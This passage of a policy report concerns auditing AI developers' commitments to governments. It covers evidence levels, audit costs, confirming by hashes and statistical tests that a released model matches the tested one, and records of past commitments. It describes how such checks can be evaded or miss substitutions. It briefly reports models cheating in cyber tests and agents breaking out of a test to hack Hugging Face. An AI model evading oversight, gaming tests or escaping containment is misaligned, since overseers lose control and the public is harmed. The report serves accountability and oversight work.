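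The checker should write down the deliverables and the standard of proof before looking at any results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend this for audits because it stops people from adjusting the criteria to fit what they found. The checker should also save a dated copy of every public record, since records can disappear. In June 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that White House officials had told CAISI to remove its announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

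### Five levels of evidence

The levels below rank records by how much a reader has to take on trust. Examples marked with an asterisk are invented, and the others come from earlier sections.

| Level | Safety | Supply chain security | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company statement | OpenAI says it now monitors models in training in real time | Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls | Google DeepMind says almost 190,000 British researchers have used AlphaFold |
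| 2. Confirmation by the government partner | NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations | A ministry says it has seen the company's register of chips* | An institute says its staff received the promised access to a model* |
| 3. Published output | UK AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview | A bill of materials that anyone can read* | The 2025 study of poisoned training data by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute |
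| 4. Test by an independent party with access | An outside auditor sets off a company's alarm and times the response* | Outside cloud providers test a Claude model's security for the Pentagon without Anthropic's supervision | A university repeats a joint study on the same model* |
| 5. Repeated independent inspection | The auditor returns every quarter without notice* | Inspectors count chips against the register twice a year* | An outside accountant checks every six months how many credits researchers have used* |

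The same record can belong on different levels, depending on the claim being checked. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview is a published output that proves Anthropic gave the institute access. If Anthropic claimed instead that the model could not complete a certain attack, the report would be an independent test of that claim.

A higher level of checking is not always worth paying for. If a company promised a white paper, the paper itself is enough to show that the company delivered, and an inspector would add nothing. Promises about internal practices, such as protecting weights or monitoring models in training, need at least level 4 because outsiders have nothing to look at.

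Independent tests also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues divide them into four "AI Assurance Levels". The first two correspond roughly to level 4 above and the last two to level 5.

| Assurance level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; use of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice |
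| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, test logs and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; skilled concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Unknown methods of evasion |

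Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if significant investment began quickly. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, but their account of what each level can miss is a useful warning against overselling such audits.

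In almost any check, an auditor can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, a developer may run its public product well while an internal model has weaker controls and wider permissions. The auditor should therefore name the system it examined when reporting the result, and readers should not apply that result to other systems.

### A worked delivery sheet

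Suppose a government and a developer signed nine commitments a year ago. Every entry in this example sheet is invented. Before starting, the checker decided to count a commitment as delivered only if the evidence reached level 2. For each commitment, the sheet gives the highest level for which the checker found evidence of delivery.

| Commitment | Record sought | Found after 12 months | Level | Result |
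|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: give the institute a new model at least 10 working days before release | Institute's test report | Report published; it gives 12 working days of access | 3 | Delivered |
| Safety: report break-ins by its models within 72 hours | Duty desk's log | Desk has published nothing | None | Unknown |
| Safety: have an outside auditor examine internal controls | Notice signed by the auditor | Company says the audit is complete but does not name the auditor | 1 | Unknown |
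| Supply chain: protect weights to RAND's SL3 | Letter from outside attackers | Company says it meets the level | 1 | Unknown |
| Supply chain: bring a 20 MW data centre into use | Network company's confirmation | Network company expects to connect the site in two years | None | Missed |
| Supply chain: show the department a register of chips | Department's note of the inspection | Department has not replied | None | Unknown |
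| Research: provide $1 million in API credits | Department's list of grants and use | List shows that researchers received and used the full amount | 2 | Delivered |
| Research: give local scientists a new tool 60 days early | Dated list of research groups | No list | None | Unknown |
| Research: share usage data by region | Statistics office's receipt | Office declines to comment | None | Unknown |

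With *D* commitments delivered, *U* unknown and *N* in total, the delivery rate lies between two limits:

lowest rate = *D* ÷ *N* = 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 22%

highest rate = (*D* + *U*) ÷ *N* = (2 + 6) ÷ 9 ≈ 89%

The delivery rate is lowest if the company missed all six unknown commitments and highest if it delivered them all. The company demonstrably kept only two of the nine commitments and demonstrably broke only one, so a critic and the company could each truthfully cite the figure that supports their case.

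Ignoring the unknowns gives a delivery rate of two out of three, or 67%, which is probably too high. Companies and ministers publicise success more readily than failure, so missed commitments are likely to be more common among the unknowns than among the known outcomes.

Better records narrow the range by letting the checker settle more commitments. Each one settled narrows it by about 11 percentage points, one-ninth of the total. Proof that a commitment was delivered raises the lower limit, and proof that it wasn't reduces the upper limit.

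| New record | Delivered | Missed | Unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 1 | 6 | 22%–89% |
| The duty desk's log shows one incident, which the company reported after 40 hours | 3 | 1 | 5 | 33%–89% |
| The department confirms that it inspected the register | 4 | 1 | 4 | 44%–89% |
| The company's access list shows that local scientists got the tool on the day of general release | 4 | 2 | 3 | 44%–78% |
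| The last three records show one delivery and two failures | 5 | 4 | 0 | 56% |

The first two new records would cost almost nothing because public bodies already hold them, so a checker with little money should begin with these government files. The most expensive item on the sheet is the test of weight security, which requires months of work by expert attackers.

The standard of proof also changes the result. If the checker accepted company statements, the audit and the weight security claim would count as delivered, and the range would start at 44% instead of 22%. The sheet should therefore state the standard next to the percentage.

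A single rate gives all nine commitments equal weight, though some matter more than others. A company could keep its two easiest commitments and fail to report a serious break-in. The full list should accompany the percentage so that readers who care most about safety can count the safety rows separately.

### Is the tested model the released one?

To find out whether the public got the model that the institute tested, checkers can compare the files, the answers or both.

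To compare files, the institute and the company compute a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short fingerprint used in model signing that reveals nothing useful about the weights. On release day, they hash the weights on the company's servers. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

The second measurement is the weak point, because a company could compute the hash of the tested files while its servers ran different ones. Secure hardware can solve most of this problem. A "trusted execution environment" is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, and the chip can sign a statement of what is running inside it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small open model this way on one Nvidia chip. When the chip handled 64 requests at once, the protection reduced the text it produced per second by less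 than 3%. The result may not hold for frontier models, which run across many chips. The checker also still has to trust the chip's maker.

A hash is also an unreliable test of whether a model's behavior has changed. Many companies compress a model's weights to save money, which changes the hash completely but often has little effect on the answers. A model with the same weights, and therefore the same hash, can become more dangerous if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift". A checker therefore needs both the hash and a list of the instructions, filters and tools that were in place during the test.

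Comparing answers tests the whole system as customers use it, but the evidence is statistical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the problem as comparing two samples of text, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tried this and several other methods on swapped models.

- Asking the model what it is usually gave the name of its family and developer. Questions about its size or compression produced correct answers less than 5% of the time.
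- Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right about 50% of the time when they had to tell a compressed version from the original, which is no better than guessing.
- The comparison of two samples did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version.
- Comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word was more sensitive, but many companies do not reveal them. In March 2025 Anthropic's service did not.

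Cai and colleagues also found that honest commercial services gave different answers from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Across 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly, even with randomness switched off.

A newer method allows for such differences. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, has the auditor run a copy of the claimed model and measure how surprising each answer is to that copy. For each token, *s* is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the copy gave it), *H* is the surprise the copy would expect on average, and σ² is the variance. The score for a whole answer is:

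*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √Σσ²

An ordinary answer scores close to 0. An honest provider may use a different randomness setting from the auditor's copy, so the auditor first adjusts the copy's setting until the batch's scores average about 0. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with those from honest configurations.

TokenRhythm tested the method with 200 questions at a time. The method wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The worst result came in a setting where the substitute was an earlier release from the same model family. There, the method never detected a swap of a tenth of the answers, even with 400 questions. This result is the most relevant one for a government, because an institute's usual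 worry is a slightly different version of the same model.

*API-TAIL* also needs the weights of the claimed model, which an institute doesn't have if it tested a closed model through the company's servers. The institute can keep the answers from its original test and ask the same private questions after release, but a company could recognise those questions and send them to the tested version instead of the released one. The institute should therefore mix in new questions and use ordinary customer accounts.

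Hashes and comparisons make up for some of each other's weaknesses, so the clause below uses both. The numbers are placeholders.

> At the end of testing, the company and the Institute will record a hash of the tested weights and a list of the instructions, filters and tools in use. On the day of release, the company will tell the Institute in writing whether the hash still matches and describe every other change. The Institute may send up to 2,000 questions a month through ordinary customer accounts. Within 30 days of release, the Institute will publish whether it found the released system to be the same as the tested one, changed in ways the company disclosed, or changed in other ways.

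### Testing without exposing secrets

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds free software for working with confidential data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the test must stay secret. Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that the work draws on PySyft, an OpenMined program that lets researchers analyse information without seeing or copying it. The owner keeps the data on its own computers, and the researcher sends a program for the owner to approve and run. The researcher receives only the result.

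That protects only one side's secrets. To protect both sides' secrets, the institute and the company can load the questions and the model into secure hardware that neither can look inside, and take out only the score. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses, according to Brundage and colleagues. NIST presents the CAISI agreement as research that will inform voluntary standards, and the example NIST gives is measuring AI's effect on productivity. Relying on the method to test a frontier model's cyber abilities would be premature.

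A score alone can also be misleading. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that an agent can seem to book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way. Testers have to read the full record of the agent's steps to find the mistake. UK AISI needed the same kind of record to catch models cheating in its cyber tests. An agreement for confidential testing should therefore let a few named testers read complete records inside the protected system.

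Simpler methods are available now. Auditors can work in a room at the company, on computers the company provides and monitors. The company can also show its most sensitive documents to one or two members of the audit team, who answer questions from the rest. Companies already use similar arrangements when they examine each other's finances before a merger.

### Who should check

| Checker | What they can see | Main weakness | Best suited to |
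|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Unreleased models and the company's technical staff | It depends on the company's cooperation, and ministers may control what it publishes | Whether access and testing took place |
| Paid auditor | Internal logs, controls and staff, if the company agrees | The company may choose, pay and replace the auditor | Security and internal controls |
| National audit office | The government's files and spending | It usually has no right to inspect the company | Whether the department did its part |
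| Parliament | Ministers, officials and documents | It has few technical staff, and foreign executives may decline to attend | Getting dates and explanations on record |
| Journalists and the public | Published records and answers to information requests | Refusals, exemptions and delay | Finding out whether anything happened at all |

Government institutes know best whether testing took place, but they are partners in the agreement. An institute that reports late access may embarrass its own minister and a company whose cooperation it needs. It is best placed to supply the facts, such as the dates of access, and someone else should judge whether the commitment was delivered.

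A paid auditor can see more of the company but has a financial reason to please it. Rules in other industries treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that such a limit would be hard to meet in a field with so few clients, and they want companies to stop paying their own auditors directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop the evaluations.

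National audit offices have long checked whether departments did what they said they would. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that four federal departments had not fully implemented key cloud security practices, according to Executive Gov. A similar audit of an MOU could check whether a ministry had named a contact, asked for the promised access and kept a record. Failures to take these steps are common reasons why partnerships achieve nothing.

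A parliamentary committee could ask for the delivery sheet a year after an agreement becomes public and question the minister about every item marked "unknown". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called Britain's agreement with OpenAI "very thin on detail" in the week it became public, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. She also asked for guarantees about data security. In the Medicare portal case, most of the known dates come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

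Information requests are cheap and can show that nothing happened, which no press release would announce. In response to one, the British government admitted that its technology department had run no trials under the OpenAI agreement (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026). Broad requests can fail. When the Department for Culture, Media and Sport was asked in 2025 for all its current and former agreements with a list of companies, it withheld everything because of the legal limit on costs (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025). A request about one agreement, one deliverable and one period is more likely to succeed.

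### Doubts about CAISI's independence

Even a skilled checker is of limited use if officials can stop it from publishing. In June 2026, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times. Testing continued inside the government. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

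On 12 October, CNA, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press made public the request that staff report informally to a White House office.

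Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The accounts of the new arrangement come mainly from unnamed people, and none describes an altered finding. But outsiders could not detect an alteration when CAISI publishes nothing. Its work now gives outsiders level 2 evidence at best.

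### The unpublished testing framework

The framework that the White House completed under the executive order raises a similar problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported on 10 September 2026 that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". This is a company statement (level 1), and the standards used in the process are not public.

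Several parties demanded that the AI review framework be published. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House, and a coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the text released. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. The headline's allegation is not evidence of corruption, though secrecy makes it hard to disprove. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. Small developers who had not seen the rules could not prepare for the review.

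The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order concentrates power in the director of the NSA, who both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that outside assessors check this work. They would come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

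These centres take no money from AI developers, which is an advantage over paid auditors. However, under the Federation of American Scientists proposal, the Defense Department would designate them, and it already funds several. The department includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but a company in conflict with the department might not regard them as neutral. It would help if they sent their reports to Congress as well as to the NSA.

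### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary to keep test questions out of training data and dangerous methods away from attackers. Attackers could also use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which model to steal and what to use it for.

Governments also have a reason for secrecy that has less to do with public safety. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the framework mainly serves to give the US government a head start in learning what new models can do. That knowledge could help it attack other countries' systems and defend its own, and publishing it would lose the advantage. The columnist also concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret tests, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence. If he is right about the purpose, the public can learn little from a completed review about whether a model is safe.

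Opponents of the secret framework mostly accept that some details should stay classified. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* calls for narrow restrictions on information that could help an attacker. It argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This position is better because the arguments for secrecy concern the contents of tests and barely address who takes part or when.

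| Can usually be public | Should usually stay secret |
|---|---|
| Definition of the models covered and the types of risk tested | Exact questions and answer keys |
| Names of the developer, the tester and any outside assessor | Methods that defeat safeguards |
| Dates of access and number of days | Unfixed weaknesses |
| Hash of the tested weights | The weights and internal design |
| Whether the company replied to each serious finding | Detailed results that would help an attacker |

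Even a name and a date can reveal an unreleased model. The institute can prevent this by withholding the notice until the model is released, or for a fixed period if the company abandons it. In the meantime, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the secret part and confirm that the public part matches it.

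## What checks of past commitments found

Academics, journalists, campaigners and members of parliament have tried to find out whether AI developers kept their promises to governments. The largest check covers promises made before the MOUs. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

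### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

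Across the 16 companies, this produced 480 scores. A company got a point on an item if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, so each company's score depended on its own disclosures. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

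| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that make no audio or images got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 12 showed that they advance AI safety research |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; two showed that they shared information with a government |
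| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% | Two covered every risk that the commitment names |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least 10 scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it all three points. The companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points (17%) without Palantir's three, and 11 (23%) with them. The overall average of 53.3% includes Palantir's three points. Weight security has the lowest average either way.

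### What the scores leave out

A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company that has done the work can still score zero. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it watches for disloyal staff, since those staff could read it.

Google's score on sharing information with governments shows how large the error can be. The researchers gave the point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. But by the study's cut-off, Google DeepMind had been working with the British institute for over a year, which the company described in a post published a year later.

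The method can also overstate companies' performance. Leaving out the four indicators on marking content lowers the average from 53% to 47% (197 of 416 points). Every company got a point for belonging to a forum because all had joined a large consortium run by the US institute. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

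The commitments covered less than a reader might infer from the scores. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that never released such a model had little to do under the commitments, but the researchers still scored its leading model.

The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies would probably have described their models' abilities anyway, because that helps sell them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have raised their scores, but the six are also large or well-funded developers with more staff to write reports.

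Journalists had reached similar conclusions with less evidence. A year after the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and marking content than on sharing information. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said the commitments were still a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation.

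### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This commitment is one of the easiest to check because it required companies to publish something by a set date.

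A few weeks after the French summit, 11 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

| Original signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| With a framework on METR's list in March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Without one | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

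The eleventh company, Magic, was not one of the original 16, so ten of the 16 (63%) had published something, or nine (56%) if a draft does not count. The other six had missed the deadline. Some of the ten may also have missed it, by publishing in the weeks between the summit and METR's count.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, so some of them may have had little time to meet the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories and 12 companies with a published policy.

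These numbers measure only whether a company published a framework. The framework could lack a clear threshold, or set one so high that no model would ever reach it. Companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so some of the ten had done most of the work before they promised it.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, and critics say Google broke that promise. On 25 March 2025 the company let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free but published nothing about its safety tests. Developers usually publish safety test results in a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how it performed in testing.

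Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. The quotation comes from a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. Fortune (2025) found the card still missing on 9 April, 15 days after the release, and reported that critics considered this a breach of both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

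Google published a card afterwards, but the criticism continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and added that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5.

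The spokesperson said that tests had taken place but gave no dates, which does not address the lawmakers' complaint about how late the public could read about them. Calling the model "experimental" is also a weak excuse, because anyone could use it and the risk to the public depends on who has access.

Google's better defence is that the Seoul commitments, as Freshfields summarises them, set no deadline for reporting on a new model. If a safety report is meant to inform people before they use the model, Google clearly published late. But without a deadline, it is unclear whether Google broke its commitment. A drafter can prevent this argument by making the report due on the day anyone outside the company and its testers can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

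The case also shows that a score can quickly go out of date. Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting, including the point for safety evaluations, based on evidence that ended less than three months before the release.

### British answers on delivery

Nobody has scored the MOUs in the same way. For Britain, much of the public record consists of ministers' written answers to parliamentary questions, and most of these contain few facts.

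In July 2025 an MP asked what progress the government had made with Anthropic since February. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the department had "continued to deepen its collaboration" with the company but gave no example of a result, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page that republishes such answers. Another question, in March 2026, was whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan replied without listing any or saying that there were none, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

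Narayan did give three examples of work with the companies: Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government website; OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice; and, before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed "dozens" of weaknesses that UK AISI helped to find. The last example is the strongest official claim about safety under the MOUs, and it goes further than NIST's account of similar work in the United States, which included no number. But Narayan did not say how serious the weaknesses were or how many remained, or mention Google DeepMind in this part of his answer.

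Outsiders cannot fill these gaps by asking which models UK AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security concerns, according to Parallel Parliament. Secrecy is reasonable before a release, but the MP had asked about models that were already public. The refusal means a company could withhold a model from the institute without anyone outside government finding out.

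### OpenAI's missing trials

Seven months after the OpenAI agreement was signed, the British technology department acknowledged that it had run no trials under it. The department was answering a request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. Valliance's co-founder told UKTN that public trust would suffer if the government's main partnerships made no visible progress.

However, the MOU contains no promise of trials, and other departments were free to use OpenAI's products. In October 2025 the company announced that civil servants at the Ministry of Justice would use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) describes that agreement as building on the MOU, and says the same of an option for some customers to keep their data in Britain. The company's account and the answer to the request can both be right, because the request covered only trials "under the memorandum" and only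 one department answered it.

Even the work at the Ministry of Justice is unclear. OpenAI described an agreement for civil servants to use its chatbot, while Narayan described a collaboration to "support businesses with AI innovation". These may be separate projects or different descriptions of the same one. A better request would have asked each department how many of its staff were using OpenAI's products and when they started.

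### Google DeepMind's laboratory and datasets

Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that by late February 2026, eleven weeks after the Google DeepMind MOU, the work was "still in its early phases for many commitments". Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) lists AI datasets among the unfinished subjects. Lloyd admitted how little had happened, which is rare among these answers, and her position was fair so early in a 36-month agreement.

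The automated laboratory has a clearer deadline, because Google DeepMind promised to open it in 2026. In March the government still expected it to open "this year", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). In an April job advertisement, Google DeepMind was still "establishing" the laboratory, which it calls the Materials Discovery Laboratory. There seems to be no reliable public report that it has opened, and the company has until 31 December to open it.

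Baroness Lloyd said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying for the whole laboratory project and that the government had no part in running it (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). The government will therefore not have broken a promise if the laboratory opens late, but ministers who cite it as a benefit of the partnership are relying on an opening date they do not control.

### Delivery so far in Britain and Australia

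The table compares the main promises with the public evidence, using the five evidence levels. "None" means no such evidence seems to be public.

| Promise | Evidence | Level | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic: continue research with UK AISI | Joint study of poisoned training data; report on Mythos Preview | 3 | Delivered |
| UK–Anthropic: help citizens find government services | Minister says the assistant is in development | 2 | Under way |
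| UK–OpenAI: work together to understand and reduce risks | UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra | 3 | Delivered |
| UK–OpenAI: explore use in public services | Ministry of Justice agreement; no trials by the technology department | 2 | Partly delivered |
| UK–Google DeepMind: priority access to models for UK AISI | Minister says the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | Access delivered; priority unknown |
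| UK–Google DeepMind: priority access to tools for British scientists | None | None | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind: open a laboratory in 2026 | Job advertisement | 1 | Unknown |
| Australia–Anthropic: technical exchanges with safety institutions | None | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic: A$3 million in credits for Australian institutions | Company has named the projects but not the amount used | 1 | Unknown |
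| Australia–Anthropic: use the Economic Index to study effects on work | None | None | Unknown |
| Australia–Microsoft: research with the AI Safety Institute | None | None | Unknown |

The best evidence is on the safety promises made in Britain, because UK AISI publishes some of its work. But the MOUs may have added little, since the institute was already working with all three companies before they signed, and the companies could keep their promises by continuing that work.

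Little is known about Australia's results, partly because its agreements date only from April 2026. After less than a year, this is weak evidence of failure, but by April 2027 the department should be able to say when any exchanges took place and what amount of credits was used.

On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In the letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient".

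### Anthropic's revised pledge

A company can also change a commitment before it is tested. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

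The argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while several rivals are close behind, the rivals will soon release similar models, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the pause will have protected nobody. This is a serious objection to a promise that binds only one company.

Critics can reply that a pause matters most in a close race, which is when the new policy no longer requires one. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

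The revision also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. As Freshfields summarizes them, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, with no exception for competition. Anthropic may still be able to technically comply, since each company sets its own thresholds, but a government that relied on the earlier policy now has a weaker assurance.

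The new policy replaces the pledge to pause with published plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and with Risk Reports. Outsiders can at least check that these documents exist, while a pledge to pause produces no record to check until it applies.

A checker should count withdrawn promises separately from missed ones but keep them in the total. Suppose a company made ten promises, kept six, missed two and withdrew two. It kept 60% of its promises, but the figure rises to 75% if the withdrawn ones are left out. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments alongside what the company has done to meet it. Such a page is more useful if it also keeps the old wording and the date of each change.

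### Which promises companies kept most often

On the public record, companies most often kept promises to publish a document, join a forum or continue research they were already doing. They did worst on protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses and testing for every named risk. In the categories used for the MOUs, their record was strongest on research and some safety promises, and weakest on supply chain security.

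The evidence is too weak to show that companies really keep security promises less often. The share of promises that a check on public evidence finds is roughly the share that companies kept multiplied by the share of those that they disclosed:

observed rate = share kept × share disclosed

Suppose companies kept 70% of their promises in each area, but disclosed 90% of what they did on public reporting and only 25% of what they did on weight security. A checker would find 63% of promises kept on public reporting (0.7 × 0.9) and 17.5% on weight security (0.7 × 0.25). These figures nearly match the 64% and 17% in the White House study, even though the companies in this example kept the same share of their promises in both areas.

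Some of the gap is probably real. Strong protection for weights is expensive and slows down a company's own researchers, while a small team can write a safety framework in a few months. Rewards for finding weaknesses are a better test, because a company that wants outsiders to report faults has to advertise the reward. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, and secrecy explains little of that result.

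Identifying failures also depends on public records. The clearest missed commitments in Britain involve data centres, where planning decisions and grid connections are publicly recorded. There are no equivalent records for priority access or technical exchanges, so the public could not distinguish a company that did nothing from one that met its commitments in private.

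## What follows when a commitment is not kept

A company that breaks a promise can face anything from an awkward headline to a large fine, depending mostly on what it signed and who heard the promise. The table lists these consequences from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | What someone must prove | Who can act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | That the company made the promise and missed it | Anyone | Embarrassment, sometimes late delivery |
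| Loss of the partnership | Nothing, if the agreement is non-binding | Either party | Cooperation ends |
| Loss of contracts | A ground in the contract or the purchasing rules | The public buyer | Termination or exclusion from later work |
| Action for deceptive statements | That a claim was likely to mislead customers about something important to them | In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | An order, monitoring, sometimes money |
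| Breach of contract | A binding contract, a broken term and usually a loss | The other party | Compensation, sometimes an order to perform |
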